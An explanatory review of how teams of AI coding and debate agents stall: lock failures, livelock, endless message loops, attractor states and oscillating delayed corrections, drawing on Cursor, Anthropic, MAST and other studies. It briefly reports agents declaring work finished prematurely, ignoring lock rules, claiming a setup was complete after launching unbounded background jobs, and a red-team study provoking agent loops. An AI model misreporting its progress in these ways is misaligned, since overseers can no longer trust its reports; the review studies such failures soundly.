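Cursor, which makes a programming tool built around agents, tried several of these methods while its agents were writing a web browser from scratch. At first the agents had equal status. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin later put the output at that of one to three agents.

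Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so a team would be unable to get past this level if each agent needed the lock for a third to a half of its working time. Claiming a task should take far less time than that. But Lin's agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, tried to acquire locks they already held, and sometimes changed the file without a lock. More prompting did not help. Software could have enforced the locks and made them expire, so the result is mainly evidence against locks that rely on agents to follow the rules.

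Cursor then switched to optimistic control, which Lin found simpler and more robust, but progress was still poor. With nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes for long periods without advancing the work. A version check can't detect this problem because small, safe changes rarely conflict, so the system accepts them.

The next designs gave agents different roles. Planners divided the project into tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin describes several revisions. One version moved at the speed of its slowest worker. Another gave a single agent so many duties, from planning to merging code, that it stopped launching new workers and declared the job finished before it was. In the final design, a root planner owns the whole project and can hand parts of it to subplanners, which can do the same.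 Workers don't talk to one another. Each works on its own copy of the code and sends one report to the planner that requested the task.

This structure removes most opportunities for livelock, because workers that never see each other's messages can't react to them. It is also a form of single leadership, since one planner is responsible for each part of the project. Some conflicts still occur when workers merge their changes, and Cursor decided to tolerate them. An earlier design sent all changes through an "integrator" agent, but Cursor removed it because it became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers. The final system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

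Lin's posts usefully record what went wrong in a large project, but they can't show how much each change helped, because Cursor also changed models and prompts along the way. Lin believes that prompts mattered most. Commits per hour measure only activity, so agents that kept undoing each other's work could still produce many commits per hour.

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler hierarchy, in which a main agent may start sub-agents whenever it sees fit. They ran the widely used programming agents Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks with this ability switched on and off. The benefit depended on the size of the task. Sub-agents raised Claude Code's success rate from 7.1% to 21.4% on LoopsBench, which had the longest tasks, but lowered it from 83% to 59% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of small repairs. They also multiplied token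 use by 1.41 to 3.31, depending on the agent, and made the average run slower in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark.

A hierarchy can also leave agents waiting instead of conflicting. In one of these runs, Kimi Code's main agent assigned 22 commands of a program to 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to report. It allowed them two hours, although the whole task had a limit of 40 minutes. When time ran out, the main agent had integrated none of their work, some commands were missing, and the program passed 92 of its 440 tests.

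### Sixteen agents and one kernel bug

A team can also get stuck because its agents see the work as a single task. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic experiment in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The project took two weeks, cost nearly $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code.

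The team had no planner. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git forced the second to pick another. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one. Later, each agent could work on a different small program that the compiler had to handle.

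Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. Carlini does not explain why the task locks failed to prevent this. A lock on a task's name keeps agents apart only if they have other tasks to choose from, and these agents could see only the first bug that stopped the kernel from working.

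Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, a compiler he knew could compile the kernel correctly. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Agents with different selections of files found different bugs and could fix them at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these required another technique.

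Lin saw the same pile-up at Cursor, caused by a rule that the code had to be completely correct before every commit. A single typo could stop the whole system because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor relaxed the rule and accepted a small, steady number of errors, trusting that some agent would soon fix each one. Lin suggests a final clean-up before release.

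Both remedies reduced the number of agents reacting to the same event without needing a better lock. Carlini's remedy depends on a trusted reference that can stand in for the unfinished parts, and many projects don't have one.

### CoAgent's case against both classical methods

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that neither locking nor ordinary optimistic control suits agents. Agents work for minutes at a time, so a lock can block everyone else who needs the file for that long, and a rejection can throw away minutes of work. Agents also read far more than they change, searching whole code repositories and listing everything on a system before they begin. Under locking, they therefore hold read locks on many files, which leads to frequent deadlocks when they want to write. Under optimistic control, a change to any of those files can invalidate an agent's work.

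The classical methods also assume that a system can hold changes back until they are approved, or reverse them afterwards. But an agent repairing a running service has to see the effect of one change before choosing the next. The service can't be copied for each agent, and undoing a change may take a special procedure.

Their main example involves two agents on a live cluster of computers. A faulty update has left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A has to find and repair every affected service. Agent B has to create a *canary*, a trial copy of one service that will later receive a small share of real traffic. Agent A lists the affected services before the canary exists, and Agent B copies the bad software before Agent A repairs it. Both report success, but the canary still has the bad version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would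 have had the good version.

CoAgent tells an agent when something it has read changes and lets the agent decide what to do. If B learns that the software version has changed, it can update the canary and leave the rest of its work alone. But sending such notices to every agent can cause a livelock. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, another must set *y* to half of *x*, and both numbers start at 64. The first sets *x* to 32, the second then sets *y* to 16, and the first changes *x* to 8. The agents keep responding to each other's changes and never finish, even as the numbers approach zero.

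Lyu and colleagues prevent this by ranking the agents before they start. The rules are as follows:

- When an agent reads something, it sees changes by agents ranked before it and none by agents ranked after it.
- When an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the software notifies the later-ranked agent, which decides whether to revise its work. Notices never go the other way.
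- Changes take effect immediately. If they arrive out of rank order, the software undoes the later-ranked ones and puts them back in order, using an undo procedure that each tool must supply in advance.
- An agent that wants to do something irreversible, such as sending an email or making a payment, must wait until every agent ranked before it has finished.

In the example with *x* and *y*, the first-ranked agent sets *x* to 32 and is done. The second sets *y* to 16 and is also done, because its change doesn't trigger a notice to the first. In a larger team, no other agent can disturb the first-ranked agent, so it finishes. After that, no other agent can disturb the second, and so on down the ranking. The number of agents that can still cause disruption only falls, so it is a progress measure of the kind described earlier. This argument holds only if each agent can finish when left alone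 and correctly judges which of its actions a notice affects.

They tested the protocol on ten pairs of tasks, running each method ten times per pair with the inexpensive model DeepSeek v4 Flash. The last column of the table gives the result for the canary example.

| Method | Average speed (one agent after the other = 1) | Problems | Canary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 1 | None from conflicts | 50.2 seconds, correct |
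| No coordination | about 1.5 | Only 13% of trials passed | 31.8 seconds, wrong |
| Locking | 1.04 | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 53.1 seconds, correct |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 0.95 restarts per trial | 63.7 seconds, correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | Agent misjudged a notice in 5 of 100 trials | 32.8 seconds, correct |

Locking removed almost all the benefit of working in parallel. Optimistic control was slower than using one agent at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens, while CoAgent used 1.15 times as many. In the canary example, optimistic control made B discard about 32 seconds of work because A had changed services that B had only looked at. With CoAgent, B corrected the canary with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's change.

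CoAgent did well on conflicting tasks, but Lyu and colleagues designed the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, so the results don't show how often agents conflict in ordinary use. Each test also had only two agents. In a team of twenty, the last-ranked agent could receive notices from nineteen others and might have to revise its work many times, and one slow agent near the top of the ranking would delay every email and payment from the agents below it.

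### A smaller estimate of the cost

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, measured lower overhead for both classical methods. The experiment tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three small jobs: an editor and a reviewer changing the same document, a planner handing work to an executor, and three agents passing a support ticket along. Khan ran 100 sessions for each combination of model, job and method.

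With GPT-4o, locking used no more tokens than running without any control on the first two jobs, and the pattern was much the same with Claude. On the support tickets, where agents had to wait for locks and retry, locking used 62% more tokens with GPT-4o and 124% more with Claude. Optimistic control used about as many tokens as no control in all three jobs, although in a more sensitive comparison of matched sessions it used about 8% more on one of them.

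Khan then increased the number of conflicts in a separate test with GPT-4o mini. Under optimistic control, the increase in token use was about 1.08 times the rate at which work had to be abandoned, so a rate of 0.5 added about 54%. Each rejection therefore required roughly one more model response. Khan concludes that the common fear of a tenfold penalty is wrong for these workloads.

That conclusion also fits CoAgent's figures, since even its worst case under optimistic control used only 2.33 times the tokens. The remaining difference probably comes from the tasks. In CoAgent's tests the agents were bound to clash, and the loser had to restart a long job. Khan's agents did less work between reading and saving, so they had less to repeat.

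Khan reports lower token use, but the agents also lost work. In the sessions with an editor and a reviewer, both locking and optimistic control discarded the reviewer's change every time. In a scripted version of the experiment, locking silently dropped 285 of 700 operations. An agent whose work never reaches the file is starving even if the run uses few tokens, so comparisons should count finished work as well as tokens.

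### Which of these failures are livelocks?

A lost update is a single event. If the reviewer overwrites the writer's paragraph, the two agents may go on to finish the report without it. The lost update becomes part of a livelock only if the agents' reaction leads to another overwrite. For example, the writer might restore its paragraph from an old copy, which deletes the reviewer's correction, and the reviewer might then restore the correction from its own old copy, which deletes the paragraph again.

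Two agents can create an interface mismatch even when they edit different files. In an example from *Position*, a set of slides from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, one agent writes code that uses a function called f_A while another agent renames the function to func_A. Each file is fine by itself, but the program fails when it tries to find f_A. A single correction would fix this. But if both agents correct it, one by restoring the old name and the other by adopting the new one, the program breaks again, and they could repeat this indefinitely.

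These problems need different remedies. A version check prevents lost updates, but it catches a mismatch only if it also covers the files an agent has read, as S-Bus's does. Even the broader check doesn't ensure that the agents' contributions agree. When Khan had several agents write to the same record, all the final texts contained contradictions with S-Bus's check on, compared with 85.6% with it off. This was because the check preserved every contribution, including the ones that contradicted each other. To prevent a livelock, someone has to decide whose change takes priority or which agent is responsible for the file.

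Li and colleagues examined 1,062 runs in which programming agents could start sub-agents, and found 804 coordination failures in 650 of them. Conflicting writes made up 26.5% of the failures, and missing agreements about interfaces made up 0.6%. Many of the conflicting writes did not lead to a loop. In one run, a sub-agent replaced two files that the main agent had already finished and tested. The main agent noticed, reconciled the two versions, and passed the official test.

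The category closest to livelock is the "unchanged retry", which accounted for 3.1% of the failures. In one case, Claude Code's main agent kept replacing stalled sub-agents with new ones that had the same instructions and no access to earlier findings. Each new sub-agent read the same source code and repeated the same experiments. After four attempts the deadline arrived, and the required program file did not exist. The classification has no category for livelock, so a run in which two agents kept undoing each other's edits would probably count as a conflicting write.

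## Why do agents keep exchanging messages after the work has stopped advancing?

Locks and version checks protect files, but they don't limit conversation. Two agents can message each other for days without conflicting over a file, and they may carry on after they have finished the job or after it has become clear that they can't finish it.

### How often do agent teams repeat themselves?

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 traces, full records of what the agents in a team wrote and did. The traces came from seven frameworks for building agent teams and covered programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. Most runs used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models.

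Six experts first read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and noted every kind of failure they saw, without a predefined list. Three annotators then labelled small sets of traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The resulting list, called MAST, has fourteen failure types. OpenAI's o1 then applied it to the whole collection. On a test set that the experts had also labelled, o1 found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct.

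Three of the fourteen types concern agents that carry on without need:

| Failure type | Meaning | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | Repeating a step that is already complete | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Not recognising that the conversation should end | 12.4% |
| Conversation reset | Restarting a dialogue for no good reason and losing progress | 2.2% |

The fourteen percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found and not of all the runs.

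None of these figures is a rate of livelock, because MAST has no separate category for loops between agents. The published example of step repetition comes from a team of agents fixing a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. The planning agent wrote the same opening analysis twice, and another agent planned the same code search twice. Each agent repeated its own earlier step, so neither loop was between agents.

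In one example of a failure to stop, two participants looped over a mathematics problem about ribbon for gift bows that left out the amount of ribbon. One agent replied that nobody could solve the problem without that number. Its partner told it to continue, the agent asked for the number again, and the partner repeated the instruction. The partner's wording was identical each time, so it was probably a fixed message rather than a model's reply. In MAST's scheme, a conversation reset is a failure between agents. A single reset only loses progress, but the team is in a loop if it restarts every time it reaches the same point.

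Repetition can also be part of normal work. An agent that reads a file a second time may be checking that its change worked. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST's categories to other agents, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Stopping sooner is not always better, since another 6.2% of the failures in MAST came from teams that stopped before they had finished.

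### Four attempts to start a loop

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. One case study began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

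The researchers then tried to start a real loop. Somebody who did not own the agents gave instructions to two of them, Ash and Flux, both of which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The four attempts ended differently:

- Ash had to look for recently changed files until nothing had changed. It found one, waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.
- Ash had to write the time of each check into a file and monitor that same file, so every check would change the thing it was checking. Ash handed the job to two background programs with no stopping rule and reported that the set-up was complete.
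- Ash had to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code for comparison. After about six minutes it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.
- Ash and Flux each had to answer the other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, until the owner stepped in.

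The instructions explain much of the difference. The first told Ash when to stop. The last required both agents to reply and ask another question, with no end point, so they were following instructions when they kept going. The case study had one trial of each kind, so it shows that such a loop can last more than a week but not how often one starts without such instructions.

The nine-day exchange used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, or about 5,000 words, which an alarm for unusual spending could easily miss. It would also have looked like project work to someone skimming the log, because Ash and Flux designed a protocol for coordinating agents, though nobody had asked for one.

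### When each repair breaks another check

Agents with a real task can get into a similar state if fixing one fault creates another. Suppose the writer has to summarise six findings in at most 150 words. The reviewer checks length and coverage but reports only the first fault it finds. The writer uses about 30 words for each finding.

| Version | Findings covered | Words | Reviewer's objection | Writer's repair |
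|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 180 | Too long | Removes two findings |
| 2 | 4 | 120 | Two findings missing | Puts them back |
| 3 | 6 | 180 | Too long | Removes two others |
| 4 | 4 | 120 | Two findings missing | Puts them back |

By version 41 the writer has resolved forty comments, but the summary still fails one check. The number of resolved comments is a poor measure of progress here because it rises every round. The number of failed checks is a better measure, and it has stayed at one since the start.

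One solution is to write 20 words per finding, which would fit all six into 120 words. The writer misses this solution because it responds only to the latest comment, and each comment by itself suggests cutting or restoring a whole finding. If the reviewer reported the results of both checks every time, the writer could see that it has to keep all the findings and shorten them.

Now suppose each finding needs 30 words. No version can pass both checks. Someone has to raise the limit or drop a finding, but neither agent has permission to do either.

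A *hand-back loop* has the same cause. The reviewer finds two different figures for the same quantity in the report and asks the writer which is right. The writer can't tell from the file, so it asks the reviewer to confirm. The reviewer can't tell either and asks the writer to check. Each message is reasonable, and each agent can truthfully report that it is waiting for an answer. The exchange about the gift bows was such a loop, because one participant needed a number and the other could only send the problem back.

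### Why neither agent stops

In all these exchanges, one agent's output becomes the other's input, nothing useful comes in from outside, and neither agent can end the conversation.

A language model continues a text in a way that fits what came before, so it tends to answer a compliment with thanks and "continue" with another attempt. Each answer joins the transcript and makes more answers of the same kind likely. Information from outside the transcript can interrupt this pattern. The agents in Carlini's compiler project, for example, could get such information by running tests. The writer and the reviewer have only the report and each other's comments, and they cannot learn which of two figures is correct by rereading these.

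Agents can have trouble ending an exchange because the software that runs them often calls the model whenever a message arrives, so even "I have no further comments" can trigger a reply. In another of the case studies by Shapira and colleagues, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute a conversation and answered again each time somebody new addressed it. The people writing to Ash were human, but the problem would be the same with another agent.

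Loop gain also applies to the number of messages. If two agents each answer every message, each message produces one more, and the exchange neither fades nor grows. If three agents share a channel and each answers every message from the other two, each message produces two more, and the tenth round alone contains 1,024. But if each of two agents ignored one message in ten at random, their exchange would end after nine replies on average.

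### Conversations that settle into a pattern

An *attractor* is a state or set of states that a system tends towards from many starting points. Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in debates between language models in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They used seven models and 20 controversial topics, told one side to support a statement and the other to oppose it, and let the two debate for 20 turns. Some debates were between copies of the same model and others between different models.

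They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, with similar numbers for replies with similar meanings. They then subtracted the average for the topic, which left mainly the differences in how the models talked. Copies of the same model tended to end with similar numbers whatever the topic, and different models ended with different numbers.

One score offered as evidence for this is weak. It compares a model's distance from its nearest neighbour with the spread of its own final replies, and it exceeds one for every model. But the formula can't give less than one, and it gives two for a pair of models with identical sets of final replies. Four of the eight published scores are below two. The repeated runs are more convincing, because the models ended up in similar regions when Ko and Geiping reran some debates with different random seeds. The models also separated when they had no side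 to defend.

When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to a copy of itself. Some models shifted toward their partner more than others. On a scale from 0 (the model ends where it would have with its own copy) to 1 (it ends where its partner would have), Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. So the pattern a conversation falls into depends on which models are talking.

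Most debates also became friendlier, although one side still had instructions to oppose the other. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement with the previous turn rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last, and the share of rebuttal fell from 16% to 6%. Grok 4.1, however, kept its strong position to the end.

This friendliness took the place of argument in a debate about school uniforms. Gemini Flash Lite opened with mild praise for GPT-4o mini's argument, and GPT-4o mini returned the praise. By the later turns, they were thanking each other and admiring each other's commitment in nearly the same words every time, with almost no new argument. Ko and Geiping mention a stronger case that Anthropic reported in 2025. Over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each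 copy returned the other's warmth slightly more strongly, which would be positive feedback with a loop gain above one.

Claude Haiku sometimes pointed out the pattern. In a debate with Gemini Flash Lite about banning phones in schools, it asked whether the two had tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it. Gemini praised the question as insightful and went on agreeing. Later Claude described the cycle: Gemini states a position, Claude adds a complication, Gemini incorporates it, and the discussion becomes more abstract. Pointing out the loop did not end it, because Gemini agreed with that description too.

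In a conversation between two copies of Claude Haiku, one wrote that it needed to "gently interrupt this pattern". Other models also used more language about ending the conversation when paired with Claude Haiku. None of them could end it, because the experiment ran for 20 turns whatever they wrote. An agent that can both recognise a loop and leave it might do better, but these debates did not test that.

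### Longer conversations and simpler models

Older models not trained as assistants can get stuck in a cruder way, by falling into repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected the base versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, which only continue text. Each model read only the other's latest output, of at most 50 tokens, and continued it. Of 50 conversations with different opening sentences, 35 became repetitive within 25 turns. In one, the models ended up listing local places they liked to visit, such as the grocery store and the library. Once repetition started, it usually lasted until the end of the conversation.

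The other 15 conversations did not fall into a repetitive loop, but some drifted far from the opening sentence, and a few jumped suddenly to lists or code. These results are weak evidence about current agents, which see more of the conversation and have instructions to follow. But they show that models can fall into repetition without politeness or a shared design, because the two models came from different companies and had no training in conversation.

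Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, ran much longer conversations with newer models. In each, three copies of one model talked for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or assigned roles. The researchers ran three such conversations with each of five models: Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

The models kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving away from where it began. The researchers measured this with cosine distance, which is 0 for two texts with the same numerical representation and grows as they diverge. The average distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was only 0.192. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely, by 0.14 on the same kind of measure.

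"Collapse" is a strong word for this, because a separate measure of the range of meanings within a stretch of text, on a scale up to 1, fell by only 0.02 during a run. That range was already narrow at the start. The comparison with Reddit is also uneven, because people there bring in news, links and personal experience, while the models had only one another's messages. Because the models had no task, the experiment doesn't show how often agents with a task end up in the same state.

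Kong and colleagues found the same early movement and later levelling off when a single model read its own output. A conversation can therefore stop developing without a second agent, and it is enough for a model to keep reading text from the same closed loop.

Flattery does not seem to be the main cause either. The researchers altered the internal signals of Llama 3 8B to reduce its bias towards compliance by 58%, but its conversations still narrowed as before. They propose that the model copies from the transcript. Some of its components, known as induction heads, find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and favour the words that followed it, so a phrase that has appeared often is likely to appear again. In 759 cases of such copying, the copied continuation was the model's most likely next choice 61% of the time, and the copying became modestly stronger as the conversation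 went on. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the evidence is correlational and comes from one small, old model.

### Settling, cycling and chaos

A feedback loop can settle at one point, repeat a cycle, or wander without repeating. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) shows a simplified language model loop doing all three.

Instead of picking one next token, Jones's loop takes the list of numbers that represents each possible token, averages these lists according to the tokens' probabilities, and feeds the average back as the next input:

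*x*ₙ₊₁ = Σ *p*ₜ(*x*ₙ) *e*ₜ

*x*ₙ is the input at step *n*, *e*ₜ is the list of numbers for token *t*, and *p*ₜ(*x*ₙ) is the probability the model assigns to that token given the input *x*ₙ. The prompt stays the same, and each new average replaces the previous one.

The loop gain is the factor by which one step grows or shrinks a small difference between two inputs. It is determined by the combined effect of 1 divided by the temperature, the spread of the tokens that the model considers likely, and the sensitivity of the network itself. If small differences grow on average, two almost identical starts drift apart, which is the main sign of chaos, whereas if they shrink, the loop settles or repeats.

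At very high temperature the first factor is tiny, and Jones proves that the loop settles at the same point wherever it starts. At very low temperature one token usually has nearly all the probability, so the spread almost vanishes and the loop tends to repeat itself. Chaos appears at temperatures in between, mixed with ranges where the loop still repeats. By varying only the temperature, Jones found this mixture in eleven of fourteen models of the standard kind.

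The loops can also be read as text by taking the most likely token at each step. One cycle repeats "is it" forever, and another starts paragraph after paragraph with "The existence". In one small model, both cycles could occur at exactly the same settings, and the starting point determined which one the loop entered. At a nearby setting, the loop was chaotic and alternated irregularly between "The existence" and "The question".

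Two agents in a chat differ greatly from this. They choose actual words, usually with some randomness, and they read a transcript that grows with every message. The conversation therefore never returns to an earlier state, even if its last ten messages are identical. Jones states that ordinary generation with a growing context is a different system.

One of Jones's tests suggests that the results carry over poorly from the simplified loop to ordinary use. When Qwen2.5-7B answered 4,000 multiplication questions normally, its accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower with prompts that made the simplified loop chaotic, but the gap disappeared after Jones allowed for the difficulty of the questions. So the mathematics shows what feedback through a language model can do, but it can't be used to predict whether a writer and a reviewer will settle, cycle or wander.

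Jones ran the same loops twice and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly alters rounding. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. A small disturbance usually dies out in a repeating loop, which illustrates why such a loop is hard to dislodge.

### What gets a conversation out of a loop?

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how large a disturbance has to be to move a loop lastingly away from the kind of text it was producing. Kaplanski fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted extra text at a chosen step. After grouping the outputs by similarity, Kaplanski checked whether the loop had left its original group and was still outside it at the end.

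| What the model could see | Length of inserted text | Left its group and stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| The last 12,000 characters | 400 tokens | About 36% |
| The full history | 400 tokens | About 50% |
| The full history | 1,500 tokens | 75–80% |

Memory length made a large difference. With the shorter memory, the inserted text had usually dropped out of the model's input before the end, so it could no longer influence the model. A supervisor who intervenes in a long conversation between agents may have the same problem if the software discards old messages. The correction has to stay in the agents' input, for example in their standing instructions.

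The content of the inserted text also mattered. When it was one passage repeated many times, 54–58% of the loops stayed out of their original group, compared with 74–79% when it consisted of varied passages. Repeating the same reminder may therefore work less well than adding something new.

Tests of ways to break loops need undisturbed runs for comparison, because a run that ends differently by chance can look like an escape. Inserting about 40 tokens of text was enough to make half the runs end in a different group from their undisturbed counterparts, but two undisturbed runs from the same prompt also ended in different groups about 35% of the time. Even inserting 400 tokens raised the rate only about 32 percentage points above chance.

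Most of the remedies that Kong and colleagues tried also let no useful information into the conversation. They tested thirteen kinds of change, usually over 200 rounds. These included removing the models' memory, asking for diversity, mixing different models, enlarging the group to ten, and inserting random noise every 30 rounds. None reliably widened the range of meaning within a conversation. With only three runs per condition, they could have missed a modest improvement, but they would probably have seen a dramatic one.

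Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold but reduced its range of meaning from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to produce more varied output made separate runs differ from one another, but only because each run repeated different nonsense.

These findings are compatible with Kaplanski's because the two studies measured different things. A conversation that moves from one repetitive pattern to another counts as an escape in Kaplanski's experiments but would not count as broader in Kong and colleagues'. Neither study tested whether agents returned to useful work. Random noise can shift a conversation without giving a reviewer any information about which of two figures is correct.

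Some direct evidence supports giving one agent the authority to end a conversation. In ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, Cemri and colleagues saw the product officer agent close discussions without the chief executive agent's consent. They rewrote the agents' roles and gave the chief executive explicit authority to make final decisions and end conversations. With the same model and user requests, task success rose by 9.4%. Separately, they added a check of the finished program against the overall goal, which raised success by 15.6%.

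ChatDev's fault was stopping too early, so the first result does not prove that the same change would end a loop. It does show that the right to stop affects whether teams succeed. But an agent that can close a discussion without enough information may close it on a wrong answer.

A cap on the number of turns would stop the writer and the reviewer without settling their disagreement. An automatic loop detector could alert somebody to it. If each of the six findings needs 30 words, the summary needs 180 and can't meet the 150-word limit. A person can end the loop with one message that raises the limit to 200, because version 1 would then pass both checks.

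## When does a late correction make agents oscillate?

Agents can get stuck on a task with an easy solution if each correction responds to an old version of the work. Suppose the writer's report has a target of 1,000 words and is 100 words over. The reviewer needs two rounds to read and comment, so each comment gives the excess as it was two rounds earlier. In every round, the writer changes the length by a fixed share, *b*, of the excess in the latest comment:

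next error = current error − *b* × (error two steps earlier)

An error of 1 stands for 100 words too many. If the error has been 1 for three steps, the next eight rounds go like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| *b* = 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −1.40 | −1.56 | −1.08 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 |

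With *b* = 0.3, the draft becomes 26 words too short, then about 6 words too long in round 13, and the error dies out. With *b* = 0.8, the first cut leaves the draft only 20 words over, but the next two comments are still based on the original excess of 100, so the writer cuts another 80 words each time. The draft is 156 words too short in round 4, 215 too long in round 8 and 320 too short in round 13, and the swings keep growing. With up-to-date comments, the same writer would be within 4 words of the target after two rounds.

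### How strong can a late correction be?

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gives the exact limit. If the correction responds to the error *d* steps earlier, the error dies out only when *b* is positive and smaller than

2 sin(π / (4*d* + 2))

This limit is 2 with no delay, the strength at which the writer's draft alternated between two lengths in the earlier example. It falls to 1 for a delay of one step, 0.618 for two and 0.445 for three. With long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the limit, from 0.285 at five steps to 0.149 at ten.

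The formula gives the correction strength *b* at which a swing neither grows nor shrinks. A steady swing falls fastest as it passes through zero, a quarter of a cycle after its peak, so the largest downward correction must arrive then. It arrives *d* steps after the peak, plus half a step because it acts between two readings. A quarter of a cycle therefore lasts *d* + ½ steps, and a full cycle lasts 4*d* + 2. With a delay of two steps, a full cycle takes ten steps. A wave of height 1 with this period changes by at most 2 sin(π / (4*d* + 2)) per step. The largest correction is *b*, so at the limit *b* = 2 sin(π / (4*d* + 2)).

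### From one error to a team of agents

Itkin extends this to a team of agents that debates the value of a number. A few agents have verified evidence and stay at the true value. The others move part of the way towards their neighbours' estimates in each round, and they also get a late correction of the kind described above.

The agents' errors affect one another, but the equations split into separate patterns that don't. Suppose two agents talk to each other and to a third that knows the truth. In one pattern, both are too high by the same amount. In the other, one is too high and the other equally too low. Debate between the two quickly removes the difference, while the error they share fades only through contact with the third agent. Each pattern follows its own equation:

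next = *a* × current − *b* × (value *d* steps earlier)

*a* is the share of the pattern that would remain after one round of debate without correction. If debate removes nothing, *a* is 1 and the limit on *b* is as given above. With a delay of two steps, the limit rises to 0.78 when *a* is 0.5 and to 1 when *a* is 0. The pattern that fades most slowly therefore sets the limit for the whole team. Adding agents that have the correct answer never lowers this limit. These results assume that influence between agents is mutual and that each round of debate shifts their positions only moderately.

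Late messages between the agents lower the limit on correction strength. If debate and correction are both two steps late, their strengths must add up to less than 0.618 for the system to be stable, so with a debate strength of 0.4, the correction strength must be below 0.218. Debate can cause growing swings by itself if it is strong and late enough. When the two delays differ, there is no simple rule. In Itkin's example, a system with a debate strength of 0.1 and a correction strength of 0.784 is stable if both are one step late, but unstable if debate is immediate and correction is two steps late.

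A stable team can still settle on a wrong answer. Suppose a faulty agent adds 0.1 to the error at every step in the writer's equation. The error then settles at 0.33 with *b* = 0.3 and at 0.17 with *b* = 0.6. A stronger correction leaves a smaller error but brings the team closer to oscillating.

Itkin also simulated a ten-agent network, without language models, in which the correction levels off for large errors. At delays of one, two and three steps, lasting oscillations began when the correction strength was 1.017 times the predicted limit. The tested strengths were spaced at 0.033 times that limit, so the result fits the prediction as closely as the test allowed.

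### Do language models follow the equation?

Itkin then gave six language models, from Mistral-7B to Qwen3.6-35B, eight questions with numerical answers. In each round, each agent received its peers' estimates and a suggested new estimate. A program that had the right answer calculated the suggestion by subtracting half the agent's error, using either the current error or the one from five rounds earlier. This correction strength of 0.5 is far below the limit of 2 for an immediate correction, but well above the limit of 0.285 for a delay of five rounds.

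For five of the six models, the estimates varied more with the late correction than with the immediate one on all eight questions. For Qwen3.6-35B, the variation was about 4.8 times as large. With the late correction, at least 96% of these five models' runs went both clearly above and clearly below the right answer, compared with at most 4% with the immediate correction. The difference for the sixth model, Mistral-Nemo, was not statistically significant.

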